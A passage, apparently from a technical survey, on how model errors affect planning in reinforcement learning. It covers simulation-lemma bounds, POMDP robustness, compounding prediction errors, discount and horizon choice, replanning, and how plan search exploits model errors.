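No smaller bound holds for all models, because a simple example attains this one. In one model, the agent stays in a state forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step. In the other, it leaves that state with probability ε per step and then receives no further reward. This has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ε).

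These bounds apply to the forecast error of a single policy. As shown earlier, the planning loss is at most the sum of two such errors, one for the best policy and one for the chosen policy, so it is at most twice the bound.

A loss of nearly this size can occur. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step until it leaves a state for good. It never leaves under action A, and it leaves with probability 2ε per step under action B. The agent's model puts the probability of leaving at ε for both actions, so the model is wrong by ε about each and gives the agent no reason to prefer A. An agent that happens to choose B loses the amount in the last column of the table, which uses γ = 0.95, so no loss can exceed 20.

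| Transition error ε | Twice the simple bound | Twice the tight bound | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 38.0 | 19.5 | 13.1 |
| 0.10 | 76.0 | 26.2 | 15.8 |

Most environments are kinder than this one. In lecture notes on reinforcement learning, Jamieson states the lemma as an exact equation instead of a bound. In the notation used here, it reads

V(π; M) − V(π; M̂) = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V(π; M),

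where P and P̂ are the tables of transition probabilities under the policy in the two models, and the inverse adds up the discounted visits to each state. The equation multiplies every error in a transition probability by the value of the state concerned. An error therefore has no effect if it only moves probability between states of equal value. If the model misplaces a probability of 0.1 at every step, but no two states differ in value by more than 1, the forecast error is at most 20 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 1.9. The tight worst-case bound is 13.1. An agent that can soon recover from a bad state can thus tolerate a much worse model than one for which a bad state is permanent.

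### The same argument with a hidden state

The argument also works when the agent can't see the state, as long as its policy chooses actions from histories. If the observation rule is the same in both models, two runs in the same state can receive the same observation. The agent then has the same history in both and chooses the same action. The argument doesn't use the agent's belief. A wrong filter is part of how the policy turns histories into actions, so the bound already includes the harm that wrong beliefs do.

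Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, prove a bound of this kind for very general state spaces. They work with costs, which the agent tries to keep low. If c_max is the largest cost of a single step, then

planning loss ≤ 2 c_max · γ/(1 − γ)² · d,

where d is the transition error measured by the doubled total variation distance, from 0 to 2. With costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 760d. Since no loss can exceed 20, it is informative only if d is below about 0.026, which is 0.013 on the scale from 0 to 1. The argument about drifting runs gives 760ε, which is half as large because ε is half of d. The improvement comes from using the fact that costs are never negative.

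Kara and Yüksel's bound assumes that the agent knows the true observation rule. To handle an error in that rule, they suggest changing the transition and observation rules one at a time and adding the two effects. This is easy for the drifting runs, because a difference between the sensors is another way for the runs to diverge. ε is replaced by ε_T + ε_O, where ε_T and ε_O are the errors in the transition and observation rules.

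The bound is almost useless for the tiger problem. Rewards there range over 110 points, and an agent that assumes an accuracy of 0.70 instead of the true 0.85 has an observation error of 0.15. The agent actually loses 10.7, but the bound on its loss is 760 × 110 × 0.15 = 12,540. Even the tight form of the bound gives 3,257, although no policy could lose more than 2,200.

### Models that are close in a weaker sense

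Total variation can be too strict, for example when the model is on a finite grid. Under a weaker measure, two models are close if they put similar amounts of probability in nearby places. Kara and Yüksel show that planning with a model that is close to the true one in this weaker sense can still perform badly.

In one of their examples, an agent guesses the position of a target, and its loss is the squared error of the guess. The agent's sensor returns only noise. The target starts at position 1 and at every step jumps to 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the agent's model, it lands slightly short, at 1 − 1/n or −1 + 1/n, for some large n. Both the true model and the agent's model also have a rule that a target anywhere other than 1 or −1 moves to 0 and stays there. This rule never applies to the real target, but in the agent's model the first jump lands the target just beside 1 or −1,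 so it moves to 0 on the second step.

As n grows, the misplacement approaches zero, but the agent's forecast doesn't improve. The agent expects a penalty of about 1 once and none afterwards, for a discounted total that approaches γ, or 0.95. It actually receives a penalty of 1 at every step after the start, for a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ), or 19, which is 20 times the forecast. The planning loss is still zero, because 0 is the best guess after the start in both models.

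In another example, the agent sees the state but still chooses the wrong action. The state is a number between 0 and 2, starting at 0. Of the three available actions, action 2 always has a cost of 3, while actions 0 and 1 have no cost unless the state is above 1. In reality, every action moves the state to exactly 1, so always taking action 1 incurs no cost.

In the agent's model, action 1 moves the state from 0 to 1 − 1/n and then keeps it there. The agent plans to take action 1 forever, at no cost. Since it never expects to be between 1 − 1/n and 1 + 1/n, its plan for that gap has no effect on the forecast, and the plan happens to prescribe action 2 there. The true state enters the gap after one step and never leaves. The agent pays 3 at every step from then on, a discounted total of 57, however large n is. (Kara and Yüksel give 3/(1 − γ), or 60, which also charges for the free first step.)

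This plan is flawed because it was optimal only from the expected starting point. A planner that solved the problem for every state, or an agent that planned again whenever it reached a new state, would have found that action 2 is wasteful at state 1. Kara and Yüksel prove that a policy that is optimal in the model from every state becomes optimal in reality as the model improves, if the dynamics and costs are also continuous.

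Even total variation isn't enough if the error vanishes only for each action separately. In a third example, the agent chooses a number u between 0 and 1, and its model predicts that the next state will be spread evenly between uⁿ and 1 + uⁿ. For every u below 1, the state is actually spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the model's error for any fixed u disappears as n grows and uⁿ goes to zero. But costs are lowest when the shift is about 0.37, and for every n, some u below 1 produces this shift in the model. That u gets closer to 1 as n grows. The agent chooses it expecting a cost of 1.10 per step, but the actual cost is 1.42. The bounds use the largest error over all states and actions because the agent can keep choosing an action whose error hasn't shrunk yet.

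### Conditions that restore continuity

Each of these failures depends on a sudden jump, either in the dynamics or in the policy. Kara and Yüksel's conditions exclude such jumps:

- The transition probabilities in both models change gradually with the state and the action.
- The agent's model approaches the true one even if the state and action under comparison shift slightly along the way.
- Costs are bounded and change gradually, and the set of actions is closed and bounded.
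- The probabilities of the observations change gradually with the state, in total variation.

Under these conditions, closeness in the weaker sense is enough for both the forecast error and the planning loss to go to zero as the model improves. A sensor that adds normally distributed noise to a position meets the last condition, but one that reports the exact position doesn't. Noise helps because it prevents the agent from reacting to tiny differences in the state, such as that between 1 and 1 − 1/n. If the transition error goes to zero in total variation, the sensor needn't meet any condition, but the agent must still know the sensor's true observation rule.

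With a finite number of states and actions, the same models converge under the weak and the strict measures. An agent that estimates its transition model by counting will therefore approach the best possible performance if it keeps trying every action in every state. With continuous states, a list of recorded samples, like a finite grid, does not converge in total variation, no matter how long it gets. Kara and Yüksel propose either smoothing the samples into a density, which does converge in total variation, or relying on gradual dynamics and a noisy sensor.

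### Bounds that follow the belief

These conditions guarantee that the loss eventually disappears, but they don't determine how quickly. Demirci and colleagues derive explicit bounds that cover errors in both transitions and observations. They treat the belief as the state of a fully observed problem. Because the next observation is random, each model produces a distribution over next beliefs from a given belief and action. If D is the largest distance between two states, these distributions are at most 3D(ε_T + ε_O) apart in Wasserstein distance.

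The next step is to find out how much a difference between beliefs matters. Suppose that the cost changes by at most K₁ per unit of distance between states, and that one step under the true model multiplies the distance between two beliefs by at most K₂ on average. A gap of 1 between two beliefs then changes the cost by at most K₁ now, γK₂K₁ at the next step, and so on. If γK₂ is below 1, the total is at most

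L = K₁/(1 − γK₂).

This figure replaces the assumption in the simulation lemma that everything may go as badly as possible once the runs have parted. If the agent's model has the same constants as the true one, an agent that plans with its own model but updates its belief with the true one loses at most

2L · γ/(1 − γ) · 3D(ε_T + ε_O).

An agent that also filters with the wrong model has a further source of loss. Its belief error follows the recursion from the previous section: each update multiplies the old error by at most K₂ and adds a new one of at most D(2ε_T + 3ε_O). Acting on a belief that is a unit away from the correct one adds up to 2L to the loss. Over the whole future, the wrong filter therefore adds at most

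2L · γ/(1 − γ) · D(2ε_T + 3ε_O)/(1 − γK₂),

apart from a small term for the observation that the agent receives before its first action. The extra loss is proportional to the error in the model, like the rest of the bound, so it also disappears as the model improves.

Suppose a target moves between two positions a distance of 1 apart, switching with probability 0.35 per step. The sensor's accuracy is 0.85, and the two positions differ in cost by at most 1. Then K₂ is 0.72. The table lists the factor that multiplies a small transition error ε in each bound on the loss.

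| | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues, true filter | 360 | 2,070 |
| Demirci and colleagues, agent's own filter | 1,120 | 6,870 |
| Drifting runs, agent's own filter | 760 | 19,800 |
| Largest possible loss | 20 | 100 |

Using the wrong filter roughly triples the bound. For an error in the observation rule, the figures for an agent with its own filter rise to 1,540 and 9,320. The simple argument about drifting runs gives a tighter bound than the more elaborate one at γ = 0.95, but a looser one at 0.99, because its bound grows with the square of the effective horizon.

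The belief-based method also covers an agent that minimizes its average cost per step over unlimited time, if K₂ itself is below 1. In the example, such an agent loses at most 72ε per step when it uses its own filter. The argument about drifting runs gives no useful bound here, because almost any two runs eventually diverge.

These bounds apply only when K₂ is below 1. One formula for it is K₂ = (1 − δ(T))(3 − 2δ(O)), where δ is the overlap from the previous section. In the original tiger problem, δ(T) is 0 for listening and K₂ is 2.4, so the bound doesn't apply. Demirci and colleagues also consider an object that moves along a line of length 1 with normally distributed noise. They can guarantee a K₂ below 1 regardless of the sensor only if the noise has a standard deviation above 1.2, which is more than the length of the line.

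A second formula covers dynamics that pull states together, but it requires a noisy sensor. If every step halves the distance between states on the same line, normally distributed sensor noise must again have a standard deviation above 1.2, which few engineers would accept. If the sensor doesn't meet this condition, the method can't put an upper limit on the loss, though the loss may still be small.

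### Why a small error in the sensor model can be large

If the sensor is smooth enough, Demirci and colleagues can measure transition errors by Wasserstein distance, which makes their bounds useful for models on a grid. They can't measure errors in the observation rule this way, and they give an example that shows why.

Suppose a hidden state is either 0 or 1 and never changes. The true sensor returns a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with the state. The agent's model divides this range into a large even number of narrow strips, and the agent assumes that state 0 produces numbers only in the odd-numbered strips and state 1 only in the even-numbered ones. For either state, moving each reading by at most the width of a strip turns the model's distribution into the true one, so the Wasserstein distance between them is tiny. But the agent believes that a single reading reveals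 the state with certainty, when it reveals nothing. The total variation distance is 1/2 however narrow the strips are, which correctly indicates a serious error.

With such a sensor in the tiger problem, the agent would listen once and then open a door, expecting to gain 9 points per round. But it would choose the wrong door half the time and lose 46 points per round on average, which is worse than never opening a door.

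This happens because Bayes' rule compares the probability of the exact reading under each possible state and ignores what the model predicts for nearby readings. A designer who checks a sensor model by its average error in physical units, such as millimetres or degrees, may therefore miss the errors that most affect the filter.

A sharp sensor can cause the same problem when the error is in the transitions. Suppose a sensor reports whether an object's position is at least 1/2, and the object moves to 0 or 1/2 with equal probability. If the agent's model puts the second position at 1/2 − 1/n, it is almost right for large n. But in this model the sensor can never report "yes", although the real sensor does so half the time. When it does, the agent's filter has to divide zero by zero, as described in the previous section. This is why Demirci and colleagues need a smooth sensor to use the weaker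 measure for transitions.

### Using the bounds without knowing the true model

All of these bounds depend on the distance between the agent's model and the true one, which the designer can't measure directly. Data can put a limit on that distance, but a great deal is needed. To guarantee a loss below 10.7 in the tiger problem, the argument about drifting runs requires an accuracy figure correct to within 0.00013, and a standard error that small takes nearly eight million reports. Yet an agent actually loses 10.7 when the error is 0.15, more than a thousand times larger.

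With 2,000 reports, the standard error is 0.008, and the upper bound on the loss from an error of that size is 669 points. The actual loss would be zero, because the agent would still open a door at a lead of two. The bound doesn't account for this because it depends only on the size of the error, not on whether the error changes any decision.

The bound also doesn't depend on the direction of the error, so a designer can't use it to choose between trusting a sensor too much and too little. Because ε is the largest error over all states and actions, one rarely visited state with poor data can determine the bound.

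The bounds are more useful for identifying what makes a problem sensitive to model error. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the simple bound by 26 but the largest possible loss by only 5, so an agent with a higher discount factor needs a much better model to get any guarantee. Planning over a shorter horizon is one response. The equation in Jamieson's notes implies that better data will help most with transitions that can lead to states of very different value. The counterexamples suggest checking whether the dynamics change abruptly near the predicted path, whether the policy acts sensibly in states that the model predicts it will never reach, and whether the sensor model overstates how informative a single reading is.

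If the designer can list some plausible true models, computing the policy's loss in each is usually more informative than a worst-case bound. The tables for the tiger problem do this for different accuracies, and they show which errors are harmless and in which direction errors reduce performance. They give no guarantee for a model that isn't on the list, such as one in which the tiger's behavior also depends on its mood. A worst-case bound covers that model only if the designer allowed for the missing variable when estimating ε.

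## How errors grow over the planning horizon

A planner compares actions by predicting many steps ahead. Most learned models predict only one step, so the agent feeds each prediction back into the model as the starting point for the next. In practice, how the first mistake affects later predictions depends on the environment and the model. The argument about drifting runs, however, is based on the assumption that two runs never meet again once they have parted.

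### A model fed its own predictions

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one error over n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 9.6% over 10 steps, 39.5% over 50 and 63.4% over 100.

This arithmetic assumes a constant 1% error rate, but the rate tends to rise after the first mistake. A model learns from states that the environment has visited, and a wrong prediction can lead to a state unlike any of them. For example, recordings of ordinary driving contain few cars on the verge, so if small steering errors carry the predicted car there, the next prediction is little better than a guess. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which trains a model of quadrotor flight, also attributes the growth of errors to the model starting each step from a state that earlier errors have shifted away from the true path.

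Let e(t) be the distance between the predicted state and the true one after t steps, and let L be the largest factor by which one step of the true dynamics can multiply the distance between two states. Then

e(t+1) ≤ L · e(t) + (the model's one-step error at the predicted state).

If the one-step error is at most ε everywhere, the error after H steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1).

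The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a growth rate of this form. The table shows the bound for ε = 0.01.

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.05 | 0.13 | 2.1 |
| 1.10 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

It is hard to keep the one-step error within ε everywhere. If the error instead grows with the distance e(t) from the true path, as ε + c · e(t), then L + c replaces L in the bound. With c = 0.1, an environment that damps errors (L = 0.95) has the same bound as one that amplifies them (L = 1.05), and the bound after 50 steps rises from 0.18 to 2.1.

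An agent that cannot observe the state directly has the same problem when it forecasts its own beliefs. Real observations can correct a belief, but the agent's own model generates the observations in a forecast. If the agent wrongly assumes a hearing accuracy of 0.70, it also predicts future reports that are right 70% of the time, so the forecast cannot expose the mistake.

### When errors cancel or fade

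One error can undo another. Suppose that every error swaps two positions, such as the tiger's two doors. The prediction for step 50 is then wrong only after an odd number of errors, which has a probability of (1 − 0.98⁵⁰)/2 = 31.8%, compared with 39.5% for at least one error. Numerical errors cancel more strongly if their signs are random. With L = 1, fifty independent errors of 0.01 then typically add up to about 0.07, compared with 0.50 if they all have the same sign.

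Errors can also fade because the effects of past states die out. If a correct prediction has a 1% chance per step of going wrong, and a wrong one has a 20% chance per step of rejoining the true path, the chance of being wrong never exceeds 0.01/0.21 = 4.8%, however long the forecast.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested how the environment affects the growth of prediction errors. They trained neural networks to predict one step of simple linear systems, then fed the networks their own predictions. In each system, a single number determined whether disturbances shrank (below 1) or grew (above 1). The error soon levelled off in stable systems, but it rose quickly as the number approached 1 and grew too fast to plot above 1. Across their experiments, which also varied the data and the training method, the system's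 dynamics had the strongest effect on long-range error.

How fast errors grow also depends on the model. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models in small simulated environments. The error of one, MoSim, was fairly low at short range but then grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three grew much less. A plausible explanation in the paper is that these three gradually lose the details of the starting point and their predictions come to reflect only the general dynamics. Such predictions stay close to reality on average but may be too vague to help an agent choose between two actions. In a task with a spinning object, the error even fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

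Designers can slow the growth of errors. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses 100 networks instead of the usual handful. It also normalises their internal signals, which limits how far each prediction can move the state. The resulting bound grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reviews several such methods and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

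### Planning with a smaller discount factor

An agent can also rely less on distant predictions. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates two discount factors. The problem fixes γ_eval, which determines how much later rewards really count, but the agent can plan with a smaller γ. A smaller γ gives later rewards less weight, but it also reduces the influence of a faulty transition model. With γ = 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and errors in the transition model do not affect its choice.

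Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R_max, and estimates the transitions from n samples of each action in each state. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the planning loss is at most the sum of two parts:

- horizon part: R_max · [1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)]
- model part: 2R_max/(1 − γ)² · √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/η) / 2n )

The horizon part is the difference between the two effective horizons. It falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval, and more data doesn't change it. The model part rises with γ and shrinks as n grows. Its derivation is similar to the earlier one for the simulation lemma, but it also contains |Π|, the number of policies that are optimal under at least one transition rule, given the rewards and γ.

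Jiang and colleagues prove that |Π|, the number of policies the planner can choose from, never falls as γ rises. At γ = 0, |Π| is 1 if each state has only one action with the highest immediate reward. With ten states and two actions, |Π| reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when γ is close enough to 1. They compare the effect of a larger |Π| to overfitting in statistics. A planner with many policies to choose from is more likely to find one that looks good only because of chance features of the data.

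The table shows the bound for ten states and two actions, with γ_eval = 0.99, R_max = 1, 95% confidence and |Π| fixed at its maximum of 1,024.

| Samples of each action in each state | Effective horizon that minimises the bound | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 98.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | 95.2 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 84.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 96 | 52.1 |

No loss can exceed 100, so the bound is nearly useless for predicting the loss. Its trend is still informative, with the best horizon growing with the square root of the number of samples until it reaches the true horizon of 100.

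In experiments, much less data is enough. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size and gave the agent between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten random actions each. The loss was U-shaped in γ, and the best γ rose with the number of runs in almost all the problems. Its average stayed below 0.65 even though γ_eval was 0.99. An agent can choose γ by cross-validation, which means planning with part of the data and evaluating the policy on the rest. This performed almost as well as the best fixed γ for every amount of data, although a model built from a small validation set can give a poor estimate of a policy's value. *POMRL* shows that an agent can also plan further ahead if it combines a few samples from the current task with what it learned about the transitions in similar tasks.

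The tiger problem shows that a shorter horizon helps against only some errors. The table gives the lead at which an agent opens a door and the resulting planning loss, which is always evaluated with a discount factor of 0.95.

| Assumed accuracy | True accuracy | Plans with γ = 0.95 | Plans with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | lead 4, loss 10.7 | lead 3, loss 3.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | lead 4, loss 0 | lead 3, loss 5.1 |
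| 0.85 | 0.85 | lead 2, loss 0 | lead 2, loss 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | lead 2, loss 38.0 | lead 2, loss 38.0 |

The agent that underestimates the accuracy of a good sensor listens too long. A smaller discount factor makes it less patient, which removes most of the loss, but the same change hurts an agent whose model is correct. It doesn't help the overconfident agent, which already opens a door too early.

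A smaller discount factor also treats every prediction alike. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that multiplying γ by 1 − ε has the same effect on the policy as keeping γ and assuming that, with probability ε, the next state is completely random. The agent adds the same randomness to transitions it has observed thousands of times as to those it has seen once. When data are uneven, it would do better to adjust its caution to each state and action. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao and colleagues (2019) partly adjust caution in this way by letting the agent learn how fast errors accumulate around each state and choose its planning horizon accordingly. In their experiments, it learned good policies with less experience than agents using standard methods.

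### How partial observability changes the best depth

Jiang and colleagues also tested RockSample, a POMDP in which a rover uses a noisy sensor to look for valuable rocks. The agent had a correct model, but the problem was too large to solve exactly, so it estimated the value of its actions from a limited number of simulated runs. An intermediate search depth gave the highest reward. The best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Errors from too little simulation therefore had the same effect as errors from too little data.

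Lefebvre and Durand examine whether partial observability itself favours a shorter horizon. They start from the fact that, in a finite problem, raising the discount factor beyond some value γ_B no longer changes the best policy. Planning with a γ below γ_B can cause a loss, and their bound relates this loss to two properties of the problem. One is κ, the largest difference in value between two states. The other is how much the choice of action affects the next state. Let A be the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of the actions that the short-horizon and long-horizon policies choose. The loss from the short horizon is then at most

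κ · (γ_B − γ)/(1 − γ_B) · A/(1 − γ_B(1 − A)).

If actions don't affect the next state, A and this loss are both zero. The agent can then choose by immediate reward alone, as many recommender systems do. But even a little influence on the next state makes the bound much weaker. With γ_B = 0.95, the last factor is 1 for A = 1 and still 0.69 for A = 0.1. The paper derives a similar expression for the loss due to the wrong model. There, A compares the policies planned with the true and approximate models, and an added term gives the loss that the wrong model causes when measured with the smaller γ.

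Under partial observability, an agent's actions affect the situations it can distinguish no more than they affect the hidden state. These situations also tend to differ less in value than hidden states do, because the value of each is an average over several possible states. Both effects reduce the loss from planning over a short horizon, provided that the agent's policy is still nearly optimal for the hidden states. Lefebvre and Durand prove this only for the part of the loss caused by the short horizon, so their theorem doesn't show that partial observability makes a wrong model less harmful.

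They tested the idea on 10,000 random ten-state problems, grouping the states into 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 possible observations. γ_B tended to be lower when there were fewer possible observations, and an agent with only one lost nothing by planning with γ = 0. In another experiment, they trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, using five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise. The largest discount factor worked best without noise. With moderate noise, a smaller one could do better, and with heavy noise, no agent learned the task.

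This evidence is limited because the cart agents learned directly from experience instead of planning with a model, and the policy in the random problems depended only on the latest observation, which gave the agent no reason to gather information for later use. Gathering information is worthwhile only if the agent values what it can do afterwards. If the tiger problem had a third action, doing nothing for a reward of 0, an agent that knew the true accuracy of 0.85 but planned with γ = 0.5 would never listen. It would discount the reward for opening the safe door too heavily to justify the listening needed to find it. It would therefore do nothing and earn 0, whereas listening until one door leads by two reports earns 19.4. A short horizon is therefore risky in problems where the agent has to gather information before it acts.

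### Replanning after each observation

Many agents plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first action, observe the result and plan again. Engineers call this model predictive control. It limits how much errors compound, because each new forecast starts from an updated estimate of the state instead of an old prediction.

Suppose a room loses one degree per step through a draught that the controller's model omits. The room starts at the target of 20 degrees, so the controller plans no heating. If it follows a ten-step plan without checking the temperature, the room falls to 10 degrees. If it replans at every step, it measures 19 degrees, adds one degree of heat and predicts 20, but the draught cancels the heat and the room stays at 19. Replanning stops the error from growing, but an error of one degree remains because every new plan omits the draught.

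*Handling plant-model mismatch in Koopman Lyapunov-based model predictive control* (2020) demonstrates this in a simulated chemical reactor. Under the ordinary replanning controller, the reactor settled at a temperature and concentration well away from their targets. When the controller also estimated the persistent gap between prediction and measurement and included it in its forecasts, both variables reached their targets. In the room example, the controller would add the missing degree of heat in advance.

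Replanning can't undo an irreversible action. Partial observability limits replanning further, because the agent starts from a belief it computed with the same wrong model. The overconfident agent in the tiger problem can replan after every report and still lose 38.0. A policy that covers every belief already includes the response to each observation, so replanning adds nothing.

Frequent replanning can help for reasons other than correcting for model errors. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) studied a controller that pushes an object across a surface. Replanning at every step succeeded more often than replanning every four steps. But a planner with exact predictions benefited about as much, so the advantage didn't come mainly from correcting for model errors. Searching through more candidate plans gave much of the same improvement. When the experimenters changed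 the damping slightly, the planner with exact predictions still finished 44 to 56 of 64 tasks, down from 60. The controller with the learned model got steadily worse, and model errors caused most of its decline even though it kept replanning.

Replanning also takes computation, which an agent can reduce by keeping its old plan until the observed state differs too much from the predicted one. *AdaReP* (2026) analyses such controllers using a measure of how strongly the true dynamics amplify small errors at each moment, and therefore how much a small discrepancy matters.

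An agent that replans still has to choose how far ahead to plan. Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control*, derive a performance bound for replanning controllers with a wrong model. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the horizon N grows. Another part, the penalty for the wrong model, grows with N, polynomially if the dynamics do not amplify errors and exponentially if they do. With a perfect model, the bound always favours a longer horizon. *HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in experiments on four simulated control tasks, where its learned model worked best with a horizon of 6 to 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than with the standard horizon of six.

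### When the plan stops short of the goal

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) show in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* that using a short horizon and replanning often, as these results might suggest, can have drawbacks. They tested a robot arm on 16 simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, with 20 episodes per task. An expert completes each task in 16 to 53 steps. The agent had a world model that predicts the future in a compressed representation of camera images, and its goal was an image of the finished task. At every step, it predicted the results of many action sequences and preferred those that came closest to the goal image at any point in the sequence.

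| Steps imagined | New observations | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none after the first | finished task | 23% |
| 30 | none after the first | finished task | 36% |
| 5 | every step | finished task | 30% |
| 30 | every step | finished task | 52% |
| 5 | every step | five steps ahead | 76% |

Replanning from real observations raised the success rate of five-step imagination by only seven percentage points. Imagining thirty steps without feedback did better than five steps with replanning, even though errors have more time to build up in a longer forecast. The longer forecasts took six times as much computation, but this doesn't explain the whole gain. Thirty-step imagination with feedback still succeeded in 47% of episodes when given the same computation as the five-step planner.

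To separate the effect of the short horizon from that of model errors, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. Looking five steps ahead, the planner succeeded in 92% of episodes when its target was five steps away, but in only 41% when the target was twenty steps away. The learned model achieved 40% at twenty steps, so a better model would have helped little there. The short plans failed because they were scored by their distance from the target, and useful actions don't always reduce that distance. For example, a gripper may have to move around an object before it can grasp it. A five-step plan that begins this detour can score worse than one that moves straight towards the target and gets stuck.

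Compounding errors still reduced performance. When the agent imagined thirty steps ahead without feedback instead of five, its success at closing a door fell from 85% to 35%. In a separate test on variants of familiar tasks with nearby targets, the agent succeeded more than 90% of the time when it went up to ten steps without a new observation, but failed when it had to go 25. Training the model on its own five-step predictions increased the distance at which five-step plans could reliably identify good actions from five steps to ten, but longer training didn't extend it further.

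The length of imagined runs also matters when an agent uses them to train a policy. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer imagined runs produced better robot policies over the range tested, probably because the reward came only on success, which short runs seldom reached.

Nearby targets were the most effective remedy in the robot-arm tests, but they came from an expert's solution of the same episode, which a robot doesn't normally have. A more common remedy is to add an estimate of the value of the state where the plan ends. The agent can then recognise that a detour is worthwhile without simulating the rest of the task. However, this estimate can be wrong too. Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2023), in *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems*, compare the effects of errors in the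 model and in the end-value estimate for linear systems with quadratic costs. Their bound on the loss is often smallest with a one-step horizon if the model is less accurate than the estimate, and with an unlimited horizon if the estimate is less accurate.

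## How the search for a good plan finds the model's errors

A planner compares many plans and chooses the one with the best forecast. Some forecasts are too high and others too low, and the planner is more likely to choose a plan whose forecast is too high. The error in the chosen plan's forecast therefore tends to be larger than the model's average error, and it grows with the number of plans compared.

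### The best of many estimates

Suppose that every plan is truly worth 0, and that the model's estimate of each plan has an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, a plan picked at random looks worth 0, but the plan with the highest estimate looks worth about 1.5 if there are 10 plans and 3.2 if there are 1,000. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that a decision maker who takes such estimates at face value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average.

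With 1,000 plans, the forecast error is 3.2, but the planning loss is 0 because all the plans are equally good. A loss can occur if we add a familiar plan that is worth 1 and whose value the model predicts exactly. The planner then rejects that plan whenever the model values any other plan at more than 1.

| Unfamiliar plans, each truly worth 0 | Average estimate of the best of them | Chance that the planner prefers it to the familiar plan |
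|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.51 | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | almost 100% |

Each wrong choice loses 1, so a wider search makes this agent worse off although its model stays the same.

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, a planning system for self-driving cars, prove how the overestimate and the loss are related. Let e(π) be the model's estimate of a plan minus its true value. For the chosen plan π̂ and the best plan π*, the inequality from the first section then reads

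planning loss ≤ e(π̂) − e(π*).

If the model is right on average about every fixed plan, then e(π*) averages zero, because the errors don't affect which plan is truly best. On average, the planner therefore overestimates its chosen plan by at least as much as it loses by choosing it. The overestimate can be much larger than the loss, as when all plans are equally good.

Errors that all plans share do not affect the choice. A model that overrates every plan by 5 still ranks them correctly. In a 2007 correction to their simulation results, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options differ more. With two plans and the errors assumed above, the average overestimate is 0.56 if the plans are equally good and 0.06 if one is better by 3.

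Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards what the agent expected beforehand. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, the agent should halve each estimate's distance from the average. This corrects the estimates, but it changes their ranking only if some are noisier than others. The agent therefore needs to know which of its predictions are unreliable.

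*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies organisations that use a fitted model both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefit. It proves that the estimate can include a large, spurious gain even if the model is accurate and has the right form, the data come from random assignment, and the evaluation uses separate samples.

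### When a longer search gives a worse plan

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in image-based world models like the one in the robot-arm tests of the previous section. A plan's predicted cost is the distance between its predicted result and an image of the goal. One of the planners they tested was the cross-entropy method, a common search algorithm:

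1. Draw 300 action sequences at random.
2. Predict the result of each and keep the 30 with the lowest predicted cost.
3. Fit the random distribution to those 30, draw again, and repeat for 30 rounds.

Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every round. In one task, the agent had to go through a door in a wall to reach a goal in the next room. The plan succeeded in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan after 30 rounds failed in 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, this share was between 14% and 68% in seven and at most 8% in the other six.

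The search gets worse because the surviving candidates become more alike. Early on, the candidates differ widely, and the model's predictions separate good ones from bad ones. At round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was also present in their true costs. By round 20, this had fallen to 44%. Most of the predicted difference was then model error, so the planner favored candidates whose costs the model underestimated.

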